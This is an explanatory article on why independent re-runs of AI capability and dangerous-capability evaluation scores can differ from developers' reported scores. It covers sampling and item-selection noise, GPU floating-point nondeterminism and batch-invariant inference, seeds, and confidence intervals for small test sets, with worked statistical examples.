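# Sampling noise, nondeterminism and small test sets: when a re-run AI capability score disagrees with the reported one

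## What a capability score measures and why it changes between runs

A capability score is the share of a set of questions or tasks that an AI model gets right. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, publish such scores for general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They also publish scores for abilities that could do harm, such as breaking into computer networks or troubleshooting laboratory work with dangerous viruses, using tests called dangerous capability evaluations. These scores matter more than ordinary benchmark scores because a developer may have promised to add safeguards once a model's score passes some level, so a difference of a few points can determine whether it adds them. Outsiders therefore have a reason to rerun the test, and they seldom get exactly the score the developer reported.

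Such re-runs are now fairly common. Epoch AI, a research organisation, compares developers' self-reported scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, with its own results. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside evaluators to compare their early results with developers' scores and to investigate substantial discrepancies. (The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union, whose code of practice for general-purpose AI requires model evaluations to be reproducible.) It is hard to tell which discrepancies are substantial, because a re-run can differ from the published score by six points without anyone having made a mistake, while a two-point difference can occur when something has gone wrong.

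### Items, runs and tokens

An item is one question or task in the test set. A run is one pass of the model through the whole set, with one attempt at each item. The score is the share of items solved in a run, or the average of that share over several runs. The International Network instead calls a single attempt a "trial" and reserves "testing run" for a whole group of evaluations.

The same model can answer the same item differently because the software generating its text picks each token (a word or a fragment of one) by a random draw. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities and adds it to the text. Temperature controls how random the draw is. Two candidate tokens with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.69 and 0.31 at temperature 0.5, and at temperature zero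 the software always picks the more probable one. A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of pseudo-random choices, so the same seed should give the same draws. One different token early in a long piece of reasoning can change the final answer, since everything later builds on it.

Whether a model solves an item on a given attempt is partly a matter of chance, so evaluators describe the outcome with a probability. Pass@1 is the probability that one attempt succeeds, and pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a task on one attempt in five, its pass@1 is 20%. If the attempts are independent, its pass@5 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. Two evaluators who use different values of k are measuring different things, so they should not expect their scores to agree.

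### Where a difference between two scores can come from

Suppose a developer reports 52% on a 100-item test and an outside evaluator gets 58%. Part of the gap may be sampling noise, which arises because the model's answers are drawn at random, so it can solve an item in one run and miss it in another. Sampling noise shrinks with more runs or more items because lucky and unlucky attempts cancel in the average.

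Setting the temperature to zero and fixing the seed removes the random draws, but outputs can still vary. Engineers call it nondeterminism when the same model, input, temperature and seed produce different outputs. The International Network warns evaluators about this variation at temperature zero. Computer chips round the results of their arithmetic, and the rounding can depend on how many other requests the server is processing at the same time. A service without this dependence is called batch invariant. If the variation changes from run to run, more runs average it out, as they do sampling noise. More runs on the same type of chip won't remove a deviation specific to that chip, because it recurs every time.

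Item-selection noise comes from the choice of test items, not from the model's randomness. A different set of 100 equally good items might have been easier or harder for the model. *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (Anthropic, 2024) describes a test's items as one draw from a "question universe". Only adding items reduces this noise, however many times the same ones are rerun, and the items need to be independent of each other. On DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, ignoring the grouping gave an error bar only a third as wide as it should have been.

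The remaining possibility is a setup difference, a systematic gap that arises because the two evaluators ran slightly different tests. They may have used different harnesses (the software that gives the model its prompts, tools and limits and collects its answers), allowed different amounts of reasoning, or switched the model's safeguards on in only one case. According to the International Network, different companies may also serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities, for instance because one of them stores the model's numbers at lower precision to save memory. More runs or more items won't shrink a setup difference, but more runs make it easier to see because they reduce the noise around it.

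The boundary between noise and a setup difference is partly a matter of convention. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) counts prompt format and answer-extraction method as sources of "prediction noise", alongside the random draws, because an evaluator could in principle vary them and measure the effect. But when two evaluators each use a single fixed prompt, the effect of their choices doesn't average out and acts as a setup difference.

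### Standard errors, and what counts as a repetition

The usual measure of noise is the standard error, the estimated standard deviation of a score over hypothetical repetitions of the measurement. If a model has a 50% chance of answering each of 100 items correctly, the standard error of its score is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100), or 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method whose ranges contain the true value in 95% of repetitions. Here it extends about two standard errors, or 10 points, to either side of the observed score.

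A 95% interval should contain the true value in 95% of repetitions, but some methods produce intervals that contain it less often. The actual share is called coverage. If 880 out of 1,000 intervals contained the true value, coverage would be 88%, even if the intervals were labelled 95%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that the standard method is sound for benchmarks with thousands of examples but inadequate for those with fewer than a few hundred. Many tests of dangerous capabilities have only a few dozen examples.

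These definitions do not specify whether a repetition means giving the model the same 100 items again or a fresh 100. In a case from Wang, a model with no randomness in its answers takes 100 true-or-false questions and gets 50 right. It will get 50 right every time it takes those same questions, so the standard error for a re-run is zero. On another 100 questions from the same source, its score would typically move by about 5 points, because the new set would contain more or fewer questions that the model can answer. The textbook formula gives this model a standard error of 5 points, the same as for the model that tossed a coin on every item.

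### Miller's decomposition

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the algebra that separates the two. He treats the items as a random sample from a large, unseen population of possible items and splits the score on item i into two parts:

s_i = x_i + ε_i

Here x_i is the average score that the model would get on item i if it could attempt it endlessly, and ε_i is the luck of one particular attempt, which averages to zero. Write σ_i² for the variance of ε_i. With n independent items, each answered K times, the variance of the mean score is

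(Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Var(x) is the variance of x across the population of items, and it is large when the model nearly always solves some items and rarely solves others. E[σ²] is the variance due to chance, averaged over items. The standard error is the square root of the whole expression. Extra runs cannot replace extra items, because increasing the number of runs, K, reduces only the variance due to chance, while increasing the number of items, n, reduces both terms.

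For an item that the model either solves or fails, σ² equals x(1 − x). This is zero if the model always succeeds or always fails, and it peaks at 1/4 when x is 1/2. Miller considers a case where x is spread uniformly between 0 and 1, so every level of difficulty is equally common. Then Var(x) is 1/12, and E[σ²], the average of x(1 − x), is 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6. With 100 items, the standard errors in percentage points are as follows.

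| Answers per item (K) | Same 100 items again: E[σ²]/K only | Skill across the population: both parts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 5.0 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| 10 | 1.3 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 2.9 |
| no limit | 0 | 2.9 |

The floor of 2.9 points is pure item-selection noise. Getting under it takes more items, and 400 of them would halve it.

For K = 1, the two parts add up to 1/4 in this example. They also add up to 1/4 for the coin-tossing model, where Var(x) is 0 and E[σ²] is 1/4, and for Wang's deterministic model, where Var(x) is 1/4 and E[σ²] is 0. All three models average 50% and get the same textbook error bar from a single run, but their scores would behave quite differently on a re-run. A developer who publishes one score from one run, even with a correctly calculated error bar, has therefore not reported how much a re-run's score is likely to differ.

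Estimating how much a score varies between runs takes repeated attempts at each item and a record of every result. The total scores from five runs alone give a poor estimate of the spread. In a simulation with 100 items and five runs, Wang found that an estimate based on the five totals had about 500 times the variance of one based on the item-level results.

Tests with similar average scores can differ in how much performance varies between attempts at the same problem and how much it varies between problems. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) evaluated 22 models on three benchmarks. The models averaged roughly 83% on two tasks from one benchmark: word problems about small tables and judgements about whether an argument is logically valid.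 According to NIST's summary of the report, the models were more consistent across attempts at the same table problem than at the same logic problem, but their performance varied more between table problems than between logic problems.

### Fixed items and the wider population

Only the E[σ²]/K part of the variance affects a re-run on the same items with the same setup, but both parts affect an estimate of the model's general skill. Keller and colleagues call performance on the fixed set of items "benchmark accuracy" and performance on all potential similar items "generalized accuracy". An error bar calculated for one misleads a reader who applies it to the other, because it will be too narrow or too wide.

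If the scores of 52% and 58% are each an average over ten runs of the same 100 items, with difficulties spread as in Miller's example, item selection cannot explain any of the gap. The relevant standard error is 1.3 points for each score and about 1.8 for the difference, so the six-point gap is more than three standard errors. Chance is a poor explanation for a gap that large, and the evaluators should look for a difference in setup. A reader could miss this by comparing the error bars for general skill, which overlap because their standard error of 3.2 points includes item selection. With one run each, the standard error of the difference would be 5.8 points, and the same gap would be unremarkable.

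Suppose somebody uses the 58% to claim that the model can solve more than 55% of problems of this type. The narrow error bar gives an interval of about 55.4% to 60.6%, which seems to support the claim. But the interval extends down to about 52% when the error bar includes item selection, so the score does not support the claim.

Both mistakes occur in practice. The usual error bar is the standard deviation of the item results divided by √n. NIST found that on GPQA Diamond this gives intervals that are valid for generalized accuracy but much too wide for benchmark accuracy. It also found that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Wang criticizes Terminal-Bench, a test of agents with fewer than 100 tasks, for the opposite mistake. Its confidence intervals account for variation between runs but not for item selection.

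Most people who read a score want the general claim. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter *Validity* states that we almost never care about the particular items. Wang mentions exceptions such as driving-theory tests with published questions and important unsolved problems in mathematics, where solving the item is itself the achievement. For dangerous capabilities, the fixed items matter to someone checking a developer's published number, but someone deciding whether the model needs safeguards must consider the whole field of possible misuse. For that decision, even the wider error bar is probably too narrow, because experts write the items rather than drawing them at random from all harmful tasks. The Var(x) part covers chance variation in which items are drawn, and would not reveal that the writers had left out a whole type of task.

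Miller advises against lowering the temperature to make scores more repeatable, unless the evaluator wants to study the model at that temperature. If the questions in his example are true-or-false, then at temperature zero every x above one half becomes 1 and every x below it becomes 0. E[σ²] falls from 1/6 to 0, but Var(x) rises from 1/12 to 1/4, which triples the noise that extra runs can't remove. The score can also shift. With x spread between 1/3 and 1, the average is 67% at temperature 1 and 75% at temperature zero. Wang found the same trade-off in real comparisons of pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Most of the noise came from the models' varying answers at temperature 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total was about the same.

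## The same prompt at temperature zero: 1,000 runs and twelve hardware configurations

At temperature zero there are no random draws, so a model should give the same answer to the same prompt every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times and wrote 1,000 tokens each time. It produced 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

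All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 of them continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Later splits produced the rest of the 80 versions. Queens is part of New York City, so someone grading the birthplace would accept either answer. The experiment therefore measures how often the wording changes, not how much a test score would change.

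### How server load changes an answer

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store the numbers inside a language model in floating-point form, with a fixed number of significant digits and an exponent that sets the scale. Thinking Machines Lab illustrates this with a decimal format that keeps three digits. Adding 1,230 and 23.4 gives 1,253.4, which this format rounds to 1,250.

Because the computer rounds after every addition, the order of the additions matters. Suppose it adds 1,230 + 4 + 4 in the same three-digit format, rounding to the nearest value. From left to right, 1,230 + 4 is 1,234, which rounds to 1,230, and adding the second 4 gives 1,230 again. But adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,230 + 8 is 1,238, which rounds to 1,240. Unlike ordinary addition, floating-point addition isn't associative, meaning that the grouping of the numbers can change the total. When the engineers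 added eight numbers with an exact total of zero in 10,000 random orders, they got 102 different totals.

A language model computes each next token in a forward pass, which consists largely of adding up long lists of numbers. Small programs called kernels divide this work among the many cores of a graphics processor (GPU). When the server processes many requests together, a kernel can give each core whole sums to compute. With only a few requests, that would leave most of the cores idle, so the kernel splits each sum into pieces, has several cores add up one piece each, and combines the subtotals. The two methods add the same numbers in different orders, so they can give slightly different results. In one check, multiplying a row of numbers by a matrix gave one result when the row was processed alone and a different result when it was one of 2,048 rows.

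A server processes requests together in groups called batches. The size of a batch depends on how many other people are using the server at that moment, which a user sending the same prompt twice can't see or control. The server is deterministic in the sense that exactly the same set of requests would produce the same outputs, but it looks random to each user.

A tiny change in the arithmetic usually has no visible effect, because the most likely token is well ahead of the others. It matters when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of two runs whose answers to the same question diverged at one word. In one run, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the rest of the answer followed from a different word.

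### Fixing the order of addition

To make a server batch invariant, engineers must make it add the numbers in each sum in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines Lab identifies three operations that need changing: matrix multiplication, RMSNorm (which rescales the numbers representing each token) and attention (which combines information from earlier tokens).

For RMSNorm, the simplest fix is to keep each sum on a single core, even if a small batch leaves other cores idle. For matrix multiplication, the engineers used one kernel configuration for all sizes instead of the fastest one for each size. This made the operation about 20% slower than the standard library's version.

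Attention is harder because it sums over all the earlier tokens, and keeping that sum on one core can be very slow. Software normally splits the text evenly into as many pieces as it takes to keep the chip busy, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. Under a different load the number of pieces might change, which changes the order of addition. The engineers instead fixed the length of the pieces, so 1,000 tokens always become three pieces of 256 and one of 232.

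With the new kernels, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. The engineers measured the slowdown on a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, generating 1,000 texts of about 100 tokens each on one GPU. The standard software took 26 seconds and the first deterministic version took 55. A better attention kernel reduced that to 42 seconds, 62% longer than the standard software. The engineers had made little effort to optimize the kernels, so further work could probably reduce the time.

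### Twelve configurations, one run each

Yuan and colleagues measured the effect on the test scores of four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Two were reasoning models, which could write up to 32,768 tokens per answer, and two were ordinary chat models with a limit of 2,048. The tests included the 30 problems of the AIME 2024 mathematics competition and the 500 mathematics problems of MATH500.

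The researchers ran each model on each test at temperature zero in 12 configurations, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batch sizes of 8, 16 or 32. They repeated these runs in three number formats: BF16, FP16 and FP32. BF16, a common choice for running models, and FP16 both use 16 bits per number, but BF16 uses 7 of them for the significant digits and FP16 uses 10. FP32 uses 32 bits, with 23 for the significant digits. The table gives the standard deviation of the score over the 12 configurations, in percentage points.

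| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.73 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (chat) | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct (chat) | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.34 | 0.13 |

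The largest of these figures, 9.15, is a standard deviation, so the phrase "up to 9% variation in accuracy" in the paper's abstract understates how far apart two scores can be. On the A100, the distilled Qwen model solved 14, 14, 11, 13, 16 and 14 of the 30 AIME problems in BF16, so its score ranged from 37% to 53%. The L40S scores varied even more. In FP32, the model solved 13 problems on each of the six A100 configurations.

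Reasoning models vary more because their top two candidate tokens often have similar probabilities, and a longer answer gives more chances for their order to switch. In BF16, the distilled Qwen model's answers to every AIME problem diverged across the 12 configurations, after an average of 46 tokens. In FP16, the answers matched for an average of 430 tokens.

On MATH500, 99.6% of the same model's BF16 answers diverged, but its score had a standard deviation of only about 1 point. Much of the contrast with the 30-problem test comes from the number of problems. If each problem's outcome varied equally on both tests, the standard deviation would be about 4 times smaller on MATH500, a factor of √(500/30). The model also solved about 87% of MATH500, so fewer outcomes were uncertain.

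### Comparing nine points with sampling noise

For this model, changing the hardware at temperature zero moved the score about as much (9.15 points) as randomly drawing all 30 answers again for each configuration would have. With random draws, the standard deviation of a single run's score is √(E[σ²]/30), where E[σ²] is the average variance due to chance. In Miller's example with difficulties spread evenly, E[σ²] is 1/6 and the standard deviation is 7.5 points. If the model had a 50% chance on every problem, E[σ²] would be 1/4 and the standard deviation would be 9.1 points, the most that independent answers can produce.

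Twelve scores give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation. If the scores are approximately normally distributed, the 95% confidence interval runs from 6.5 to 15.5 points for the distilled Qwen model and from 3.3 to 7.8 for the distilled Llama model. The true standard deviations may be closer together than the estimates of 9.15 and 4.60.

Yuan and colleagues also ran the models with random sampling, at temperature 0.7, on six A100 configurations, and averaged each AIME score over 16 or 64 runs. For the distilled Qwen model in BF16, these averages had a standard deviation across configurations of 1.7 points with 16 runs and 0.4 with 64. If the runs are independent, multiplying by the square root of the number of runs gives a rough estimate of the standard deviation for a single run, which is 6.9 points from the 16-run averages and 3.0 from the 64-run averages. Across both reasoning models,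 all three formats and both numbers of runs, these estimates range from 3.0 to 7.5 points, with a root-mean-square of 5.5. The temperature-zero figures of 9.15 and 4.60 fall on either side of 5.5.

The researchers conclude that low precision adds variance even to sampled scores, so evaluators using BF16 need more runs. Their MATH500 results support this, since with four runs per score, the standard deviation across configurations was higher in BF16 than in FP32 for all four models, although it never exceeded 0.6 points. On AIME, however, with 64 runs per score, the distilled Qwen model's scores varied more in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which the researchers attribute to the test's small size. A standard deviation estimated from six scores is uncertain by about a third, so the AIME data can't separate the effect of the format from ordinary sampling noise.

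Averaging over 64 runs removed most of the variation between configurations. The distilled Qwen model's 18 averages, from six configurations in each of three formats, all lay between 53.4% and 55.6%. At temperature zero, its BF16 scores on the same six configurations spanned 17 percentage points.

In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) kept the hardware fixed and varied the seed. They ran nine models 20 times each at temperature 0.8 on AIME 2024, MATH500 and the 40 problems of AMC 2023, another mathematics competition. They reported a standard deviation across seeds of 5 to 15 points. The standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points on a test of 30 independently answered problems, so the upper figure is probably the difference between the best and worst runs. Twenty runs typically span about 3.7 standard deviations, so a 15-point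 span would imply a standard deviation of about 4 points, which fits the estimates from Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs.

Noise of this size had affected published claims. Researchers had reported that additional training improved a small DeepSeek model's AIME score, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found that the gains from recent methods fell within the variation between runs of the original model. They recommend at least ten runs on tests this small. Some developers had used far fewer. LIMO and Oat-Zero, for instance, were evaluated on AIME 2024 with one run at temperature zero.

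They also ran the same models on five computer clusters, and AIME scores differed by up to 8 points for one model and 6 for another. By the paper's default, each score is an average over ten seeds. With a standard deviation of 4 to 7.5 points per run, seed noise alone would typically spread five such averages over 3 to 5.5 points. The observed differences are somewhat larger, so some of the effect may come from differences between clusters that more runs would not remove. Yuan and colleagues' 64-run averages can't rule this out, because they all come from A100s.

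Both the published score and the re-run contain noise. Suppose a developer and an outside evaluator each run a reasoning model once at temperature zero on a 30-problem test, using BF16 on different machines. If each score has a standard deviation of 9.15 points, the standard deviation of their difference is √2 × 9.15, or 12.9 points. A gap of four problems (13.3 points) would be ordinary, even with the same model, prompts and grading.

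### Thread scheduling or batch size

Both groups trace the variation to rounding and the order of addition, but they disagree about what changes the order. Yuan and colleagues say it is "determined by thread scheduling", meaning that it depends on when the GPU's many parallel processes happen to run. Thinking Machines Lab rejects this explanation and quotes a sentence from the Yuan paper as an example of it. It says the order changes because the batch size changes, and that thread timing plays no part in the forward pass.

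Thread timing can change the order of addition when a kernel uses atomic adds, because each core adds its result to a shared total as soon as it finishes. According to Thinking Machines Lab, a typical forward pass contains no atomic adds. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU, it got the same result every time. The Feynman experiment is stronger evidence against thread timing as a cause, because it tests a complete model on a working server. When the lab made the order of addition independent of the batch size, all the variation disappeared, which would be surprising if random thread timing had been causing some of it.

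Yuan and colleagues compared runs on different types and numbers of GPUs and with different batch sizes. All of these changes can alter the order of addition in a repeatable way, so the experiment doesn't test their explanation, which is thread timing. Testing it would require repeated runs of one configuration with identical batches.

The claim about atomic adds has exceptions. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running language models, can customize a model with small add-on weights called LoRA adapters. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the program's batch-invariant mode replaces atomic adds in the adapter calculation with a fixed order of summation. An evaluator who tests a model customized this way without turning on that mode may therefore encounter the kind of randomness that Yuan and colleagues describe.

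If batch size is responsible, repeated runs on one machine can make the error bars too small. An evaluator who runs a test on a private machine with the same batches every time will get the same score every time and may conclude that it has no noise. Another laboratory with a different GPU may also get a stable score, but one that is several problems higher or lower, and neither would discover the difference by repeating its own test. On a busy public server, the batches keep changing, so repeated runs give at least some idea of the variation.

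### What a fixed seed guarantees

Above temperature zero, the seed fixes the random draws. Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, describe the method that most serving programs use. For every candidate token i, the software adds a random number to the model's score and picks the token with the highest total:

chosen token = the i with the largest ℓ_i + T × g_i

Here ℓ_i is the model's score for the token, T is the temperature, and g_i is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, which is bell-shaped but lopsided. The seed determines every g_i, so two computers using the same seed can disagree only if rounding has changed the scores ℓ_i enough to swap the two highest totals. At temperature zero the random term disappears.

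Karvonen and colleagues measured how often two computers choose the same token. They took text that one computer had generated and had a second computer, with the same seed, work out which token it would have chosen at each position. Over 98% of the tokens matched. Because the second computer worked from the first one's text, a mismatch didn't affect later positions. When two computers generate text separately, the texts usually diverge from the first mismatch onward. If exactly 98% of tokens matched and mismatches were independent, two 100-token texts would have a 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, chance of being identical. Under the same assumption, even with 99.9% matching, two 1,000-token texts would be identical only 37% of the time.

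Answer length makes the same difference in Yuan and colleagues' sampled runs. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which wrote short answers, scored 11.46% on AIME in all six FP32 configurations. That is hard to explain unless the researchers reused the same seeds and the seeds made the sampling repeatable. The distilled Qwen model, whose answers could be 16 times as long, scored between 53.1% and 56.3% under the same conditions.

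Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, examined token probabilities directly in four models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They ran the models on NVIDIA and Huawei chips, processing each test question alongside different numbers of other requests. Token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 shifted noticeably, while those close to 0 or 1 shifted much less. The shifts were of similar size in all the models, which suggests that some models are more repeatable because they more often give the next token a probability close to 1 or because they write shorter answers. Because rounding changes the probabilities themselves, it affects sampled text as well as text at temperature zero.

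An outside evaluator can also use a shared seed to check whether a server is running the model as advertised. The seed leaves little room for the output to vary, so large or frequent mismatches suggest that it isn't. Karvonen and colleagues built a test that measures how far each token is from the one a trusted copy of the model would have chosen. With 300 tokens, the test distinguished almost perfectly between a correctly served model and one compressed to 4 bits per number. With a few thousand tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, it also detected a wrong seed and a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0. The temperature change was harder to detect for a larger Qwen model when the correctly configured servers used two types of GPU, because harmless rounding differences were then larger.

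The test requires the model's weights, so an evaluator can use it on open models but needs the developer's help with closed ones. For open models, it also works at temperature zero without a shared seed.

### Deterministic modes

vLLM now has a batch-invariant mode, which a user switches on with a single setting. vLLM still labels it as beta, and warns that it may reduce speed. The mode works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and some AMD and Intel chips, and the developers have tested it on models including DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b. The mode also covers random sampling: with a temperature of 0.7 and a fixed seed, a request should give the same text whatever else the server is doing.

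SGLang, another open-source serving program, gained a similar mode in September 2025. *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), by LMSYS, which publishes SGLang's development notes, describes a test with 50 trials for each kind of prompt. One prompt produced as many as 18 different outputs in normal mode, but deterministic mode reduced this to one output for every prompt. The average slowdown was 34%, compared with 62% for Thinking Machines Lab's version. At that time, the mode didn't support mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token, and it guaranteed repeatability only when using one GPU or two together.

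Batch invariance makes a score repeatable on one type of machine with one version of the software. A different GPU or software version may still give different results, as Thinking Machines Lab points out. Using FP32 instead still lets the order of addition change, but makes the rounding errors so small that they rarely flip a token. On AIME, it gave the same scores on both types of GPU. According to Yuan and colleagues, it also roughly doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits, calculates in FP32, and needs 34% less memory than full FP32.

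Even in FP32, between 20% and 30% of the two reasoning models' answers to medium and hard programming problems diverged somewhere across the 12 configurations. None of these methods guarantees identical text on different hardware, although FP32 comes close for short answers.

People who test a closed model through a company's API usually can't choose the number format or control the batches. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's documentation from 2024. OpenAI offered users a seed and a "system fingerprint" to help them track changes in the service, but promised only "mostly consistent" outputs. An evaluator can tell from a changed fingerprint that a re-run used a different system, but can't use it to restore the system that produced the original score.

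### What a repeatable score leaves out

Repeatability makes a setup difference much easier to find. If an outside evaluator can reproduce a developer's answers token for token, the two are running the same test, at least on those items. If the answers diverge, they can start at the first different token and look for a changed prompt, a truncated answer or a different model version. Finding the cause from scores alone takes much longer. With 5.5 points of noise per run on a 30-problem test, each side would need about ten runs before a five-point gap equalled two standard errors, and they would still not know what caused the gap.

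But a repeatable score can be a poor estimate of what the model can do. As Miller's true-or-false example showed, temperature zero reduces noise between runs but increases noise from the choice of items. With his figures, the item-selection noise on a 30-item test rises from 5.3 to 9.1 points. Yuan and colleagues' results weaken the case for temperature zero further, because an evaluator who accepts the added noise and uses BF16 may still see the score change on another machine.

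For multiple-choice tests that the model answers without writing out its reasoning, Miller recommends scoring each item by the probability the model assigns to the correct option. This removes the noise from random draws without changing the temperature. It doesn't work for long reasoning or for agents, because the probability of eventually reaching a correct answer isn't available from a single token.

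The temperature can also shift the average score, as it did for the distilled Qwen model. At temperature zero, its perfectly repeatable FP32 score on the A100s was 43.3%, while its average at temperature 0.7 was about 54%. Unlucky answers to a few problems can't easily explain the gap, because the six temperature-zero scores in BF16 also averaged only 45.6%. Hochlehnert and colleagues also found that, in general, higher temperatures gave better peak accuracy but less stable scores. They recommend choosing the temperature at which each model performs best. A low score at temperature zero would be especially misleading for a dangerous capability, since a malicious user could choose a different temperature.

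Joshi and colleagues make a broader case against deterministic inference. They argue that a language model defines a probability for every possible answer, and that a single fixed answer hides how those probabilities are spread and can therefore hide rare but dangerous responses. If a model complies with a harmful request in 1% of sampled attempts and otherwise refuses, a test at temperature zero will probably record a refusal, however often the evaluator repeats it. A hundred independent samples would have a 63% chance of including at least one harmful answer. Joshi and colleagues think evaluators should care less about identical outputs than about a stable distribution of outputs and a stable meaning.

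This is a good argument against judging a model by one answer per question. It is weaker against deterministic computing, because the seeded modes in vLLM and SGLang let an evaluator run a test at temperature 0.7 with 100 different seeds, examine the spread of the results, and later replay any failure exactly on the same kind of machine. Rare behaviour still takes many samples to find. A response that occurs once in 1,000 attempts has only about a 10% chance of appearing in those 100 runs.

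## Twenty questions: computing the error bar of a small test set

LangChain, a company that makes software for building AI agents, has a 20-question test in which a language model must type strings of letters by calling 26 tools, one for each letter. When Bowyer and colleagues calculated 95% intervals for several models' scores on it, the usual formula gave some intervals that extended past 100% and others with zero width. They found both faults again on a 2025 AIME exam with 15 problems.

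Tests this small are common where good items are expensive. For CUAD, a test of contract review, law students labelled 510 contracts and experienced attorneys reviewed the work. The estimated cost was about $2 million, or $3,900 per contract.

### The usual formula near 0% and 100%

If a model answers a share p of n items correctly, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

The formula relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve around the true value. The square root in the formula is the standard error, and 95% of a bell curve lies within 1.96 standard errors of its centre.

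For 10 correct answers out of 20, the standard error is 11.2 percentage points and the interval runs from 28.1% to 71.9%. For 19 out of 20, it runs from 85.4% to an impossible 104.6%. For 20 out of 20, p(1 − p) is zero, so the interval starts and ends at 100%. Taken literally, that would mean a single mistake in a re-run contradicts the published score.

The formula fails here because it estimates the noise from the score. A model with a 90% chance of answering each question correctly gets all 20 right about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). The formula then estimates the noise as zero, even though the perfect score was partly luck.

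Adding items does not entirely fix the problem. A condition given by Bowyer and colleagues implies that the interval extends above 100% whenever the number of mistakes is above zero but below 3.84n/(n + 3.84). This limit is above 3 for any n of at least 14, and it never reaches 4. On such a test, a model that makes one, two or three mistakes therefore gets an interval that extends above 100%, although the overshoot is tiny if the test has thousands of items. By symmetry, one, two or three correct answers produce an interval that extends below zero.

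### Wilson, Clopper–Pearson and Bayesian intervals

The Wilson interval avoids estimating the noise from the observed score. It takes each possible true value θ, calculates the standard error that a model with that true value would have, √(θ(1 − θ)/n), and keeps θ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. For 20 out of 20, the lowest θ that survives satisfies

1 − θ = 1.96 × √(θ(1 − θ)/20)

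Squaring both sides and dividing by 1 − θ gives 1 − θ = 3.84θ/20, so θ = 20/23.84, or 83.9%. The general formula, with z = 1.96, is

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses exact binomial probabilities in place of the bell curve. Its lower limit is the true value at which a score at least as high as the observed one would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper limit is the true value at which a score at least as low would occur 2.5% of the time. For 20 out of 20, the lower limit satisfies θ²⁰ = 0.025, which gives 83.2%. In general, with k correct answers, the lower limit is the 2.5% point of a Beta(k, n − k + 1) distribution and the upper limit is the 97.5% point of a Beta(k + 1, n − k). (The Beta distributions are a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1.)

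A Bayesian evaluator starts with a prior, a probability distribution for what they believe about the true accuracy before seeing the results. A uniform prior treats every value from 0% to 100% as equally likely. After k correct answers on n questions, the updated distribution is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), and cutting 2.5% of the probability from each end leaves a 95% credible interval. Given the prior, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. Many people misread an ordinary confidence interval this way.

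| Correct answers | Usual formula | Wilson | Clopper–Pearson | Bayesian, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 20 | 28.1–71.9% | 29.9–70.1% | 27.2–72.8% | 29.8–70.2% |
| 19 of 20 | 85.4–104.6% | 76.4–99.1% | 75.1–99.9% | 76.2–98.8% |
| 20 of 20 | 100–100% | 83.9–100% | 83.2–100% | 83.9–99.9% |

The choice of method hardly matters for scores in the middle of the range. But for a perfect score, the usual formula puts the lower limit 16 points higher than the other methods do. A score of 0 out of 20 has the same gap at the upper limit, where the usual formula gives 0% and the Wilson interval extends to 16.1%.

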